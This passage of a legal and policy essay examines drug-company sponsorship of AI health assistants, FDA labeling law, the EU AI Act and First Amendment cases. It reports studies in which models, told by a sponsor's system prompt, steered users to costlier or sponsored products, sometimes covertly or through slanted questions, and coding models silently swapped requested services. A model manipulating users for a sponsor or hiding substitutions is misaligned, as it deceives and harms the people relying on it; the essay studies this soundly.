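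Even with complete separation, advertisers can reach doctors while they research a diagnosis or treatment. Sacra's *OpenEvidence monetizes physician attention*, written for investors, estimates that drug companies pay $70 to $150 per thousand advertisement views to do so. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* cites the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which advises journals not to sell advertisements next to articles on the same product. EBSCO sells a subscription tool that competes with OpenEvidence, so it has an interest in the criticism, but the editors' advice predates both companies' AI products. According to Populer's *AI-Powered CDS in Medicine*, the physician Nina Singh and the law professor Michelle Mello propose strict limits on targeting advertisements by a doctor's question. They also accept that advertising lets doctors use these tools when their employers don't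 pay for a subscription.

In its terms, OpenEvidence warns that its information has not been reviewed for compliance with pharmaceutical marketing law. This makes sense if the answers are independent, because that law mainly governs manufacturers. But if the FDA attributed an answer to an advertiser, the advertiser would be responsible for text that nobody had checked for compliance.

OpenAI has gradually opened ChatGPT to health advertisers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes a test that barred advertisements near health topics. By November 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) allowed approved US advertisers to promote hospitals, medical tests, dietary supplements, disease-awareness campaigns and several other health products and services. Prescription drugs are not on the list. Advertisements may not imitate ChatGPT's voice or appear in conversations about a sensitive health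 condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. OpenAI writes ChatGPT's system prompt, and advertisers pay for space outside the answer. OpenAI tells users that it shows no advertisements near personal health conversations.

These rules should keep advertisements away from the patient who asks whether Ozempic would help them drink less. A student who asks how GLP-1 drugs work might still see them, because OpenAI considers whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation, and the student has not. A drug company could also fund a disease-awareness campaign about alcohol use disorder that names no drug. FDA generally does not regulate such campaigns as drug advertising, so a company can use them to build demand for a new use before FDA approves it.

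Other companies place advertisements closer to the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google can show advertisements above, below and, in some markets, inside AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries. Google selects them from advertisers' existing campaigns. Microsoft keeps paid advertisements separate from Copilot's answers. Google and Microsoft both control their models' instructions, but readers may find it harder to tell an advertisement from an answer when the advertisement appears inside a summary.

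Drug makers have also formed links with telehealth companies, which sell medical appointments online. LillyDirect, which opened in 2024, directs patients who have no prescription to independent telehealth providers. In April 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that Hims & Hers, LifeMD and Ro would offer Wegovy, though it ended its arrangement with Hims two months later. The patient usually pays for the appointment and often for the drug, while the manufacturer gains a sale. If a telehealth company put an assistant on its website, it would normally write the system prompt. Patients might learn that the clinicians are independent but not whether the manufacturer had supplied wording for the assistant.

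FDA has held telehealth companies responsible for their own claims. RAPS's *FDA posts more than 100 warning and untitled letters* describes letters to such companies about compounded drugs. Those companies were promoting alternatives to the manufacturers' products, so the letters do not show how FDA would treat a telehealth company that a manufacturer supported.

### Whether sponsorship changes a model's recommendations

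Researchers have hardly tested commercial influence on health assistants. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review from October 2026, found only two relevant studies in consumer health, and neither showed systematic steering toward particular companies' products. The clearest effects came from other fields. One study of seven models that write code found that they favored certain providers and sometimes replaced a requested service without telling the user. Health assistants could behave better, because developers train models to be careful about medicine, but two studies are too few to tell.

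In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested sponsorship in flight booking. They gave 23 models a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favor certain airlines. Each model chose between two flights for a customer, one of them sponsored and almost twice as expensive. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type, and picked the sponsored airlines at random so that brand reputation would not affect the result.

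Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. A drug company that wrote even a mild preference into a system prompt could influence many answers, and the effect could vary from patient to patient. However, the flights differed mainly in price, and differences in evidence and side effects between medicines might make a model less likely to follow the company's preference.

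This experiment measured what models recommended, but not whether people followed the advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested that in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Participants chose a book to receive from a real catalog, using either a search page or an assistant based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly made one book in five "sponsored". Afterward, they asked whether participants had noticed any promotion and which books it had favored.

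| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

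Showing sponsored books first had little effect, but when the assistant promoted them in conversation, participants chose them at nearly three times the rate seen on the search page. This supports treating an advertisement beside an answer differently from a sponsor's instruction to the model. Labeling the sponsored books lowered the rate from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so labels may have helped a little or not at all. This is more troubling, since regulators and companies often rely on disclosure. Only 22% of participants in the unlabeled persuasion group reported noticing any bias.

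A person's choice of book is also much easier to influence than their choice of medicine. Readers often have no strong preference between two novels, and a bad choice does them little harm. A patient who wants semaglutide has to persuade a doctor, who may refuse. But patients know less about medicines than readers know about their own tastes, so they may find it harder to recognize slanted advice.

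An assistant may be able to favor a sponsor's product without praising it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested whether an assistant can do this through the questions it asks. In 40 simulated shopping cases, a model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% after a question designed to favor the sponsor. In all 12 cases where the choice changed, it became worse for the simulated shopper. No human shoppers took part, so the size of the effect means little, but the method would suit a drug company well. Before discussing treatments for drinking, an assistant could ask the patient in the example whether they would prefer a weekly injection to a daily tablet. The question sounds considerate, and it favors semaglutide over naltrexone tablets without the assistant saying anything false or off-label.

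Users can sometimes counteract a sponsor's instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments with twelve models and added a short request for a neutral comparison table. The request removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in every model. This could help people who suspect a bias, but most of the book buyers did not. A table can also mislead if the deployer has left a competing medicine out of the assistant's sources.

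### Four arrangements and their likely treatment

Suppose Novo Nordisk buys an Ozempic advertisement beside the answers in an assistant for doctors. Novo Nordisk is responsible for the advertisement but probably not for the answers, as long as the company that runs the assistant keeps the advertising system separate from the one that produces the answers. But if Novo Nordisk asked for the advertisement to appear whenever a doctor searched for treatments for alcohol use disorder, FDA could treat that request as evidence of an unapproved intended use, even if the advertisement mentioned only diabetes. FDA might also want to see the surrounding answers, which would differ for every doctor.

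Novo Nordisk might instead give a hospital an unrestricted grant to build an assistant for its patients. If the hospital writes the system prompt, chooses the sources and shows Novo Nordisk nothing in advance, the law would probably not attribute the answers to Novo Nordisk. The main difficulty is that a hospital that wants another grant could make its assistant more favorable to semaglutide without Novo Nordisk asking it to, and the 2014 draft has no good way to detect this.

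But if Novo Nordisk pays an app company and also supplies the assistant's reference material on semaglutide or reviews its answers before launch, it would probably be responsible under the 2014 draft for what the assistant says about the drug, even if the app company wrote the system prompt. A court might require stronger evidence of control than FDA does. But the government can use other laws, as it did against Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records to doctors' offices. The company took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker and let the maker's marketing staff help design alerts that guided doctors' treatment of pain. In 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The criminal charges concerned kickbacks, so prosecutors did not have to prove whose speech the alerts were.

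In the fourth arrangement, Novo Nordisk writes the system prompt and the app company puts its own name on the assistant. The law would almost certainly attribute the answers to Novo Nordisk, much as FDA attributes a paid speaker's talk to the company that hired the speaker. Telling patients about the sponsorship would be more honest, but it would make the attribution easier to prove, as in the Oklahoma interview. Novo Nordisk could argue that the model raised alcohol on its own, against its instructions. That argument would be credible if the prompt excluded the subject and the company had tested whether the model followed it, but would fail if the prompt told the assistant to ask every patient about their drinking and then mention the Copenhagen trial.

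## Does a system prompt act like product labeling?

A system prompt sets out what an assistant is for, much as a drug's approved label sets out what the drug is for. This comparison can mean that the prompt is itself labeling, that the model's answers are labeling, or that the prompt is evidence of a product's intended use, and each reading has different legal consequences. US law gives little support to the first reading. The other two are much stronger, at least when a drug company deploys the assistant.

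### Labels, labeling and *Kordel v. United States*

Section 321 of title 21 of the United States Code defines a label as the "written, printed, or graphic matter" on a product's immediate container. For Ozempic, that is the text on the injection pen. Labeling includes all labels, plus any other such matter that is on the product or its packaging, or is "accompanying such article". The leaflet in the box is labeling, and so is the prescribing information for doctors that people usually call the drug's label.

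The Supreme Court has read "accompanying" broadly. Lelord Kordel, a writer and lecturer on health foods, sold his own mixtures of vitamins, minerals and herbs from 1941. He also supplied retailers with pamphlets about what the products could do. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Court upheld his conviction for misbranding, even though some pamphlets had traveled separately from the products and at a different time. LexPlug's *Kordel v. United States*, a summary for law students, lists what connected the pamphlets to the products: a common origin and destination, use together in the sale, and a single distribution program. The Court reasoned that one thing accompanies another when it supplements or explains it, as a committee report accompanies a bill in Congress. Some pamphlets had a price on them, but the Court thought this irrelevant, because otherwise any seller could escape the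 law by charging for its leaflets.

In *United States v. Urbuteit*, a companion case about a medical machine, the seller sent leaflets from Florida to a practitioner in Ohio, who used them to explain the machine to patients. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the leaflets were "designed to serve and did in fact serve the purposes of labeling". A chat window could meet that test without any physical connection to an injection pen. But customers and patients were the audience for the material in both cases, whereas normally no person outside the company reads a system prompt.

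The classification matters because, under the Act's section on *Misbranded drugs and devices*, a drug is misbranded if its labeling is "false or misleading in any particular".

### FDA's guidance on software for use with drugs

Many drug companies offer apps with their medicines, for example to remind patients to take a dose. In 2018, FDA proposed in the Federal Register to apply its labeling rules to what such software shows the user, not to the software itself. FDA developed the proposal into a draft guidance, *Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, in 2023.

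The draft's definition covers software distributed by or on behalf of a drug's sponsor, the company that seeks FDA approval for the drug. The software must also produce output that "supplements, explains, or is otherwise textually related to" one of the sponsor's drugs, which is the test from *Kordel*. FDA (2023) treats all such output as labeling, whether or not the software is a medical device. Output means anything the software presents to a patient, caregiver or health professional, including audio messages and screens "whether static or dynamic". The guidance doesn't cover developers with no connection to the sponsor, even if they design their software for use with a particular drug. The same explanation of Ozempic could therefore be labeling in Novo Nordisk's app but not in a hospital's.

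FDA divides labeling into two kinds. Required labeling is text that FDA reviews and approves, such as the prescribing information. An app's output can count as required labeling if the app is essential to using the drug safely and effectively, or if well-controlled studies show that patients do better with the drug and app together than with the drug alone. The company would then need FDA's approval for certain later changes to the output. Nearly all other labeling is promotional, and the company must send it to FDA when first using it. Promotional labeling must be truthful, balance benefits against risks, and reveal important facts about what can happen if people use the drug as the labeling suggests.

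An assistant that explains Ozempic would almost certainly fall into the promotional group, because no trial has shown that patients do better with such an assistant. In one of FDA's examples, an insulin maker adds a welcome video about its insulin to a dose-calculator app that FDA has already cleared. The video needs no new device review, but the company must still submit it as promotion. Companies do not need to submit a security update that changes nothing on the screen.

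Drug companies objected that the definition was too broad. *Stakeholders concerned with FDA's definition of labeling in PDURS guidance* (Craven, 2023) reports that the trade group BIO wanted labeling to include only output that makes claims about safety or effectiveness or gives dosing information. Eli Lilly complained that the draft burdened companies even when the output would hardly affect the drug's safety or effectiveness. The Medical Information Working Group, a coalition of manufacturers, feared that the phrase "textually related" could make any text that mentions a drug count as labeling, even if it isn't promotional. AgencyIQ's *Following a 2018 draft framework, FDA unveils long-awaited PDURS draft guidance* describes a similar complaint about the earlier proposal, that FDA seemed to call output labeling merely because it accompanied a drug. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) warned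 that the classification could expose sponsors to claims of off-label promotion and to the False Claims Act.

The objection about breadth is persuasive for a screen that shows only the time of the next injection. It is much weaker for an assistant, which will often explain benefits, risks and doses. Even BIO's narrower test would cover most of what a patient would want to ask about Ozempic.

According to Craven, BIO also pointed out that patients could get outdated or badly summarized drug information from chatbots that no drug company had commissioned, and asked FDA to address those chatbots before finishing the guidance. It asked, too, whether a company "disseminates" someone else's software if it regularly helps correct the software's information about its drug.

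Other critics wanted more software in required labeling. ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, argued in *Comments on Draft Guidance for Industry* (2025) that the draft favored apps connected to hardware, such as an inhaler with a sensor, although most companies were developing standalone apps. It asked FDA to judge apps by whether they helped patients.

FDA issued the final guidance on October 20, 2026. The prescribing information may mention a standalone app if the company shows that the app is essential or brings a meaningful clinical benefit (FDA, 2026). This gives ATA Action part of what it wanted. In most cases, FDA will treat what an app displays as promotional material. Reuters' *US FDA issues guidance on apps used with prescription drugs* (2026) gives the same account. Jared Seehafer, FDA's deputy commissioner for technology, said in the announcement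 that companion apps were moving "toward tools that adapt to each patient". A chat assistant fits that description, but rules designed for fixed screens are hard to apply to text that a model writes on the spot.

### The prompt as labeling

A system prompt for an Ozempic assistant probably isn't labeling. The test in *Urbuteit* is whether the material actually served as labeling, and a prompt can't inform or mislead a patient who never sees it. FDA's draft supports the same conclusion by defining output as what the software presents to the user. The prompt is written matter about a drug, so it could count as labeling on the broadest reading of "textually related", but that reading is too broad because it would also cover an email between two Novo Nordisk employees about the wording of an advertisement.

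The conclusion changes if patients see the prompt, which could happen if a company publishes it or a patient persuades the model to repeat it. A false statement in the prompt could then mislead someone, just as one in any other output could. Ordinarily, though, patients don't see the prompt, so a regulator that wants to control what they read should look at the model's answers.

### The answers as labeling

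The case for treating the answers as labeling is strong when the deployer is the drug's maker. Novo Nordisk distributes the assistant, and the assistant explains Novo Nordisk's drug, so a written answer about Ozempic meets both parts of the draft guidance's definition, if the final guidance keeps it. A spoken answer is slightly less certain to qualify, because the statute mentions only written, printed or graphic matter, although FDA counts audio messages as output.

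Novo Nordisk could reply that Kordel chose the words in his pamphlets, but nobody at the company chose the assistant's exact words. This defense is weak if the company built the assistant to talk about its drug. Accepting it would also reward companies for checking less of what their assistants say. A better defense is that an accurate answer to a patient's own question is not promotion, though that depends on whether the company prompted the question.

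Even if an assistant's answers about Ozempic are labeling, it is unclear whether FDA should judge each answer separately or all of them together. Every copy of a pamphlet contains the same error, so a court can examine one copy, but an assistant might give the wrong starting dose in only one conversation out of 10,000. Because the statute covers labeling that is "false or misleading in any particular", that single answer could make the drug misbranded, perhaps only for the patient who received it. Alternatively, FDA could judge the answers together, by how often and how badly they mislead people. This makes more sense for a system that varies its wording, but the statute sets no acceptable error rate, and the Supreme Court did not have to consider one in *Kordel* or *Urbuteit*.

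The duty to submit promotional labeling to FDA has a similar problem, since a company can't submit answers the model hasn't written yet. Editing one line of the prompt might change thousands of future answers or none, and the company would have to test the model to find out.

For a hospital or an independent app company, the claim mostly fails, because neither is the drug's sponsor or works for it.

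### The prompt as evidence of intended use

Even if a system prompt is not labeling, it can be used in court, like a marketing memorandum, as evidence of intended use. It may be stronger evidence than a memorandum, because the deployer's software sends the prompt to the model in every conversation, whereas an employee may never read a memorandum. A prompt that told the assistant to play down a side effect could also help prove the intent to mislead that makes misbranding a felony.

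A prompt that excluded off-label uses could also help the company, but less so if its records showed that it knew the instruction regularly failed and did nothing. FDA has an exception for companies that merely know how doctors prescribe their drugs, but it doesn't similarly protect a company that knows its own assistant is recommending an off-label use.

This claim is also the only one of the three that applies to all the deployers in the semaglutide example. Intended use determines whether software is a medical device, so a hospital's or an app company's prompt matters too. If a company promised "wellness tips" on its app store page but wrote a prompt instructing the model to diagnose the user's symptoms, FDA could use the prompt to show that the company intended a medical use.

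### A sample prompt, line by line

Suppose a drug company deploys an Ozempic assistant with this invented prompt:

1. You are the Ozempic assistant. Help people who take Ozempic or are thinking about it.
2. Answer only from the prescribing information pasted below.
3. End every answer with this sentence: "Ozempic can cause serious side effects, including possible thyroid tumors."
4. If someone mentions food cravings, ask whether they would also like to drink less alcohol.
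5. Do not discuss other companies' medicines.
6. If someone has stopped drinking and is shaking or confused, tell them to call 911.

| Line | Is the line itself labeling? | Are the resulting answers labeling? | What does the line show about intended use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ozempic assistant | No | Yes, when they explain the drug | The company is addressing possible customers as well as patients |
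| 2. Prescribing information only | No, although the pasted text is labeling when people read it elsewhere | Yes, including any mistakes in paraphrasing | The company intends the approved uses |
| 3. Fixed warning | Only the quoted sentence, once patients see it | Yes | Little |
| 4. Alcohol question | No | Probably, because the question implies that Ozempic could help | The company wants people to consider an unapproved use |
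| 5. No competitors | No | Yes, when they explain Ozempic | Little, because the company has an ordinary commercial motive |
| 6. Emergency | No | Probably not, if they don't mention the drug | Very little |

Line 4 would hurt the company most. Its question makes no claim about effectiveness, but it solicits the conversation about alcohol that follows. Line 2 would not fix this, because a model that obeyed both lines would raise the subject of alcohol and then have no approved information to offer.

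Labeling law does little about some omissions, as line 5 shows. Labeling can mislead by leaving out important facts, but the rule mainly concerns facts about the drug itself, such as its risks. A patient who asked this assistant about drinking would not learn that naltrexone exists, but that omission probably would not make the labeled drug misbranded.

Line 6 is weak evidence that the company expected heavy drinkers to use its assistant, because many people with diabetes drink and a warning is not an offer of treatment. It would also be harmful for prosecutors to use the line this way, since lawyers might then advise companies to delete such instructions.

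### Differences between a prompt and a label

Anyone can read the Ozempic label online. Doctors can check a sales representative's claims against it, and a patient's lawyer can show a jury what the label left out. A system prompt is usually private, so an outsider can't tell whether an odd answer followed an instruction or ignored one.

FDA reviews an approved label before the drug goes on sale, but normally nobody outside the company reviews a system prompt. This difference is smaller for promotional labeling, which FDA usually receives only when the company starts using it. Labels also change more slowly than prompts. A company generally needs FDA's approval to add a use to a label, although it can add some safety warnings before FDA approves them. It can rewrite a prompt in a minute, or give different prompts to different patients on the same day.

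The most important difference between a product label and a system prompt is who receives it. Doctors and patients read the label itself, while a system prompt goes to a model, which writes the information they read and may depart from its instructions, particularly in emergencies. In most US states, a drug company can meet its duty to warn patients by giving their doctor an adequate warning. A warning in a system prompt would not meet that duty on its own, because doctors and patients would receive it only if the model passed it on.

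### Sales training, scope of practice and design specifications

A drug company assistant's system prompt is more like training materials for sales staff than like product labeling. Both are private instructions for conversations that aren't scripted, and a representative or a model may not follow them exactly. Courts already use training materials as evidence of what a company wanted. The comparison is weaker on accountability, because a sales representative can refuse, resign or report the company, as David Franklin did at Parke-Davis. Whether a model resists its instructions depends mainly on how its developer trained it.

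A hospital's system prompt is closer to the hospital's internal protocols, which set out how licensed staff work within limits that the hospital did not set, than to a professional's scope of practice. Scope of practice is the range of tasks that state law allows a nurse or pharmacist to perform. A prompt also specifies which tasks to perform and when to call someone more senior, but a state sets the scope of practice, and an employer can only narrow it. Writing "you are a nurse" in a prompt does not give a model a nurse's training or legal authority, just as writing it in a job description does not make an untrained person a nurse.

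Engineers would probably compare the prompt to a design specification, which states how a product should behave so that its maker can test it. This comparison works for all three deployers, and it accounts better than the other comparisons for a model that doesn't always follow its prompt. If line 3 requires a warning after every answer and the warning appears only 97% of the time, the product fails its specification. The FDA's quality rules for medical devices already require makers to document a design, test the device against it and control later changes.

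The comparison could also increase a deployer's liability. In many states, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker was careful. A patient who did not get the warning in line 3 could argue that the prompt was the intended design and the answer departed from it. Courts might reject this argument, since they disagree about whether software is a product. But if a company writes an ambitious prompt and never tests it, the prompt may be used as evidence against the company.

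Comparing a system prompt to sales training helps more in judging what a deployer intended, while comparing it to a design specification helps more in judging whether the assistant is safe. Neither sales training nor a design specification gives patients the public information that a label does.

### Intended purpose in EU law

EU law relies more on what a company states about its product. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a device's intended purpose is the use described in the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The AI Act defines intended purpose similarly for AI systems, but adds the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must prepare for regulators. A private system prompt is not on the Medical Device Regulation's list, but it could fall under the AI Act's definition through the technical documentation, which must explain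 how the system works.

The AI Act also uses the word "deployer" differently. Under the Act, a *provider* is an organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* is whoever uses the system in their work. If Novo Nordisk built an assistant on a rented model and offered it under its own name, it would probably be a provider.

Article 25 of the AI Act can turn a deployer into a provider. Suppose a clinic buys a general office assistant and writes a system prompt instructing it to choose treatments from patients' records. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an independent assessment under the Medical Device Regulation, and AI software that needs one is high-risk under the AI Act. The clinic would take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system, such as managing risks and preparing technical documentation, because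 it changed the assistant's purpose. The original provider would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule for anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, though its rules are looser for some devices that hospitals make for their own use.

In this example, a few lines of text in the prompt could move legal responsibility from one organization to another, an effect that US labeling law does not recognize. However, Article 25 does not specify whether a private instruction is enough to change the purpose if the clinic's public statements stay the same. A US agency could consider the prompt and the circumstances together. The EU approach helps honest companies know their duties in advance, but it also lets others avoid duties more easily through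 careful wording.

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), researchers at the University of Oxford, argue that general-purpose models fit this approach poorly. A manufacturer is supposed to state a device's purpose, assess the risks of using it for that purpose and collect evidence that it works. That suits software that measures tumors on a scan. But a general-purpose model can explain a blood test, suggest a dose and write a poem in one conversation, so its developer can state a broad purpose and disclaim medical use while patients ask medical questions anyway. A system prompt narrows the stated purpose without removing any of the model's abilities. EU law partly addresses this by requiring companies to consider foreseeable misuse, but only for products it already covers.

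The EU also bans advertising of prescription medicines to the public, so Novo Nordisk's assistant could not promote Ozempic to patients there, even for diabetes, regardless of its system prompt. The ban does not cover correspondence needed to answer a specific question about a medicine. EU law does not specify whether that exception, written for letters from a company's staff, includes a chat with a model.

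### Records that would make a prompt more like a label

The simplest way to disclose a system prompt would be to publish all of it. Anthropic does this for its own Claude apps. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. Journalists and researchers can check published prompts for bias, but most patients would not read them, and publishing a prompt can help people find ways around its safeguards. A prompt may also omit the assistant's sources and the filters that check its answers, which can affect a health answer as much as an instruction does.

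For patients, a short notice would be more useful. It could state who wrote the instructions, who paid for the assistant, which sources the assistant uses and which subjects it will not discuss. With the sample prompt, a patient who read that the assistant does not discuss other companies' medicines would know to ask elsewhere about naltrexone. FDA or a state could require the notice to match the prompt, so that a misleading notice would itself be a violation.

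Investigators need more detail. For each answer, the deployer could record the time, the model version, the prompt version, the documents the assistant retrieved and any changes a filter made. For each new prompt, it could record who approved it, why, and how the assistant performed in tests before and after the change. It could also publish a hash of each prompt at the time, which is a short code computed from the exact text. Changing even one word changes the hash, so an investigator could detect a rewritten prompt by computing the hash of the text the deployer handed over and comparing it with the published one.

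The AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but they may delete the automatic logs after six months unless another law requires longer. Six months is short for legal claims about health. Scott Winters sued OpenAI about a year after his blood clots, and by then a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted its record of the answers. Keeping conversations longer increases the risk to privacy, because a log of someone's questions about drinking is sensitive, and a deployer would need to restrict access to it.

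FDA could use the same records to solve its submission problem. A drug company could submit the prompt, the notice, the source documents and a large sample of test answers at launch, and again whenever it changed the prompt or the model. FDA already lets medical device makers get advance approval for a plan of future changes, including how they will test them. A similar plan for promotional assistants could let a company fix a typo in the prompt without a new submission but require one before it added a line about alcohol. Testing the configured product, as FDA has suggested for medical devices, would then show whether the assistant follows the prompt on file.

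## Does the First Amendment allow limits that depend on who is speaking?

US drug law limits what Novo Nordisk may say about semaglutide and drinking but leaves doctors free to discuss it. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are usually suspicious of laws that restrict some speakers and not others. Courts agree that the government may punish a drug company for false or misleading promotion, but they disagree about whether it may punish truthful promotion of an unapproved use. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

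### How advertising gained protection

For decades, the Supreme Court gave ordinary advertising no First Amendment protection. It changed course in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976). Virginia punished pharmacists who advertised prescription drug prices, arguing that price competition would make pharmacists careless. In one part of the state, the same quantity of the antibiotic tetracycline cost from $1.20 to $9. Consumers sued, and the Court agreed that they had a right to receive the information. It called Virginia's approach "highly paternalistic" because the state was trying to protect people by keeping them ignorant.

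States could still ban false and misleading advertisements. The Court reasoned that sellers know their own products, so they can check a claim before they make it.

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court struck down a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. It set out a test with four steps:

1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails this step, the First Amendment does not protect it.
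2. The government must have a substantial interest in limiting the speech.
3. The limit must directly advance that interest, and do so to a meaningful degree.
4. The limit must not restrict more speech than necessary. Later decisions require a reasonable fit between the limit and its purpose, not a perfect one.

This is the usual form of intermediate scrutiny, and the government has to prove that its limit passes. Wiersum (2018) argues that courts had come to apply the test so severely that it amounted to strict scrutiny, and that FDA avoided appealing its defeats to keep them from becoming broader precedents. FDA's later success in *United States v. Facteau* (2023) suggests that the government can sometimes pass the test or avoid it.

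### *Sorrell* and burdens on drug marketers

Pharmacies record which doctor wrote each prescription. Data companies buy these records and sell reports to drug makers, whose sales representatives use them to decide which doctors to visit and what to say. Vermont banned the use of such records for drug marketing unless the doctor consented, but let researchers and others use them freely.

The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Court objected that the law burdened speech because of its content and the speaker's identity, and kept only drug marketers from communicating effectively with doctors. The law did little for doctors' privacy, which Vermont said it was protecting, because it let almost everyone except drug marketers see the records.

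The Court did not hold that every limit aimed at drug companies is unconstitutional. It called for "heightened" scrutiny without specifying how strict, because Vermont's law failed even the *Central Hudson* test. Justice Breyer dissented, joined by two other justices. Political support for commercial speech had shifted. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* is an essay by the chief counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes many limits on drug promotion. It notes that lawyers from the consumer group Public Citizen had represented the Virginia consumers in 1976. In the *Sorrell* case, Public Citizen supported Vermont's restrictions.

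### *United States v. Caronia*

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem for Orphan Medical. The drug's active ingredient is GHB, a powerful sedative also known as a date-rape drug. The FDA had approved Xyrem for certain patients with narcolepsy and required a boxed warning, the most serious kind. Orphan's rules barred sales representatives from answering questions about unapproved uses. They were supposed to refer those questions to the company, but doctors whom Orphan paid to speak about Xyrem could answer them.

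On October 26, 2005, Caronia met a doctor who was secretly working with federal investigators and recording the conversation. Caronia mentioned insomnia, fibromyalgia, restless legs, Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis. When the doctor asked about using Xyrem for muscle disorders, chronic pain and daytime fatigue, he replied, "Absolutely." He called it "a very safe drug" and mentioned reports of patients as young as 14, although the label warned that nobody had established the drug's safety in patients under 16. He also suggested diagnosis codes the doctor could use for insurance. A week later, Caronia introduced the doctor to Peter Gleason, one of Orphan's paid speakers, who described more unapproved uses.

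A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce, a misdemeanor. He received a year of probation, 100 hours of community service and a $25 assessment. In *United States v. Caronia* (Chin, 2012), the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont overturned the conviction by two votes to one.

The government argued that it had punished Caronia for a conspiracy to sell a misbranded drug and had used his words only to show the drug's intended use. The majority disagreed and concluded that the government had punished him for the speech itself. Prosecutors had referred to his off-label promotion more than forty times in their closing arguments and never told the jury that it was only evidence of intent. The trial judge had also told the jury that drug companies and their representatives "are not permitted to promote" unapproved uses.

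The majority then followed *Sorrell*, finding that the government's reading of the law restricted speech by content, because companies could discuss approved uses but not unapproved ones, and by speaker, because doctors and academics could say what Caronia could not. Under *Central Hudson*, it accepted that off-label use was lawful, that promoting it was not inherently misleading, and that the government had a substantial interest in drug safety and the approval process.

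The ban failed the last two steps. The majority thought that silencing manufacturers did little to protect patients from unapproved uses while doctors could still prescribe them, and that it kept useful information from doctors. It also listed alternatives that would restrict less speech, including disclaimers, caps on off-label prescriptions, and a ban on particularly dangerous off-label uses. The majority avoided declaring the statute unconstitutional by interpreting it as not criminalizing truthful off-label promotion. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Court Says Off-Label Promotion Is Legal* (2012) says the decision still struck "right at the heart" of FDA's system, which depends on limiting what companies may say about a lawful use.

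Judge Debra Ann Livingston dissented, arguing that the crime was conspiring to distribute a drug for uses its label did not cover, and that prosecutors may use speech to prove intent. For example, an employer may generally refuse to promote someone, but not because of her sex, and the employer's own words can prove that motive. A hardware store may sell turpentine, but not as a cure for pain. Livingston warned that if a truthful claim could never make a lawful sale unlawful, FDA could lose its power to decide which products are drugs.

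She also thought the ban passed *Central Hudson*. The ban was meant to make companies test new uses, and only manufacturers could undermine that purpose by skipping the tests. Vermont's law was different because many people outside drug marketing could invade doctors' privacy.

Livingston's argument about purpose is better than the majority's. A rule can encourage companies to run clinical trials even if doctors remain free to prescribe without them. Some of the majority's alternatives would be worse for patients than a limit on advertising. For example, a cap on off-label prescriptions could stop a doctor from giving semaglutide to someone for whom the approved alcohol medicines had failed. But the majority was right to worry about a trial in which the jury heard far more about forbidden promotion than about intent.

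*Caronia* is also an odd basis for a right to truthful speech. Caronia had called a drug with a boxed warning "very safe," which was at least questionable. But prosecutors never argued that he had misled anyone, so the court treated his statements as truthful without examining them.

### What Amarin could say about Vascepa

The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review *Caronia*. Three years later, the drug company Amarin used the decision to protect statements it had not yet made. Amarin was based in New Jersey but sued FDA in New York, together with four New York doctors.

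FDA had approved Amarin's drug Vascepa, a purified fish oil, for people with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted approval for people who had lower but still high levels despite taking statins. A trial that FDA had agreed to in advance showed the drug lowered triglycerides in these patients. FDA still declined to approve this use, because trials of other drugs had raised doubts that lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks. It warned that marketing Vascepa for this use could make the drug misbranded.

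In *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (Engelmayer, 2015), Judge Paul Engelmayer granted Amarin preliminary relief and rejected FDA's argument that the *Caronia* decision depended on the jury instructions in that trial. He held that truthful and non-misleading promotion could not be the criminal act in a misbranding charge, even if the company plainly intended to increase off-label sales.

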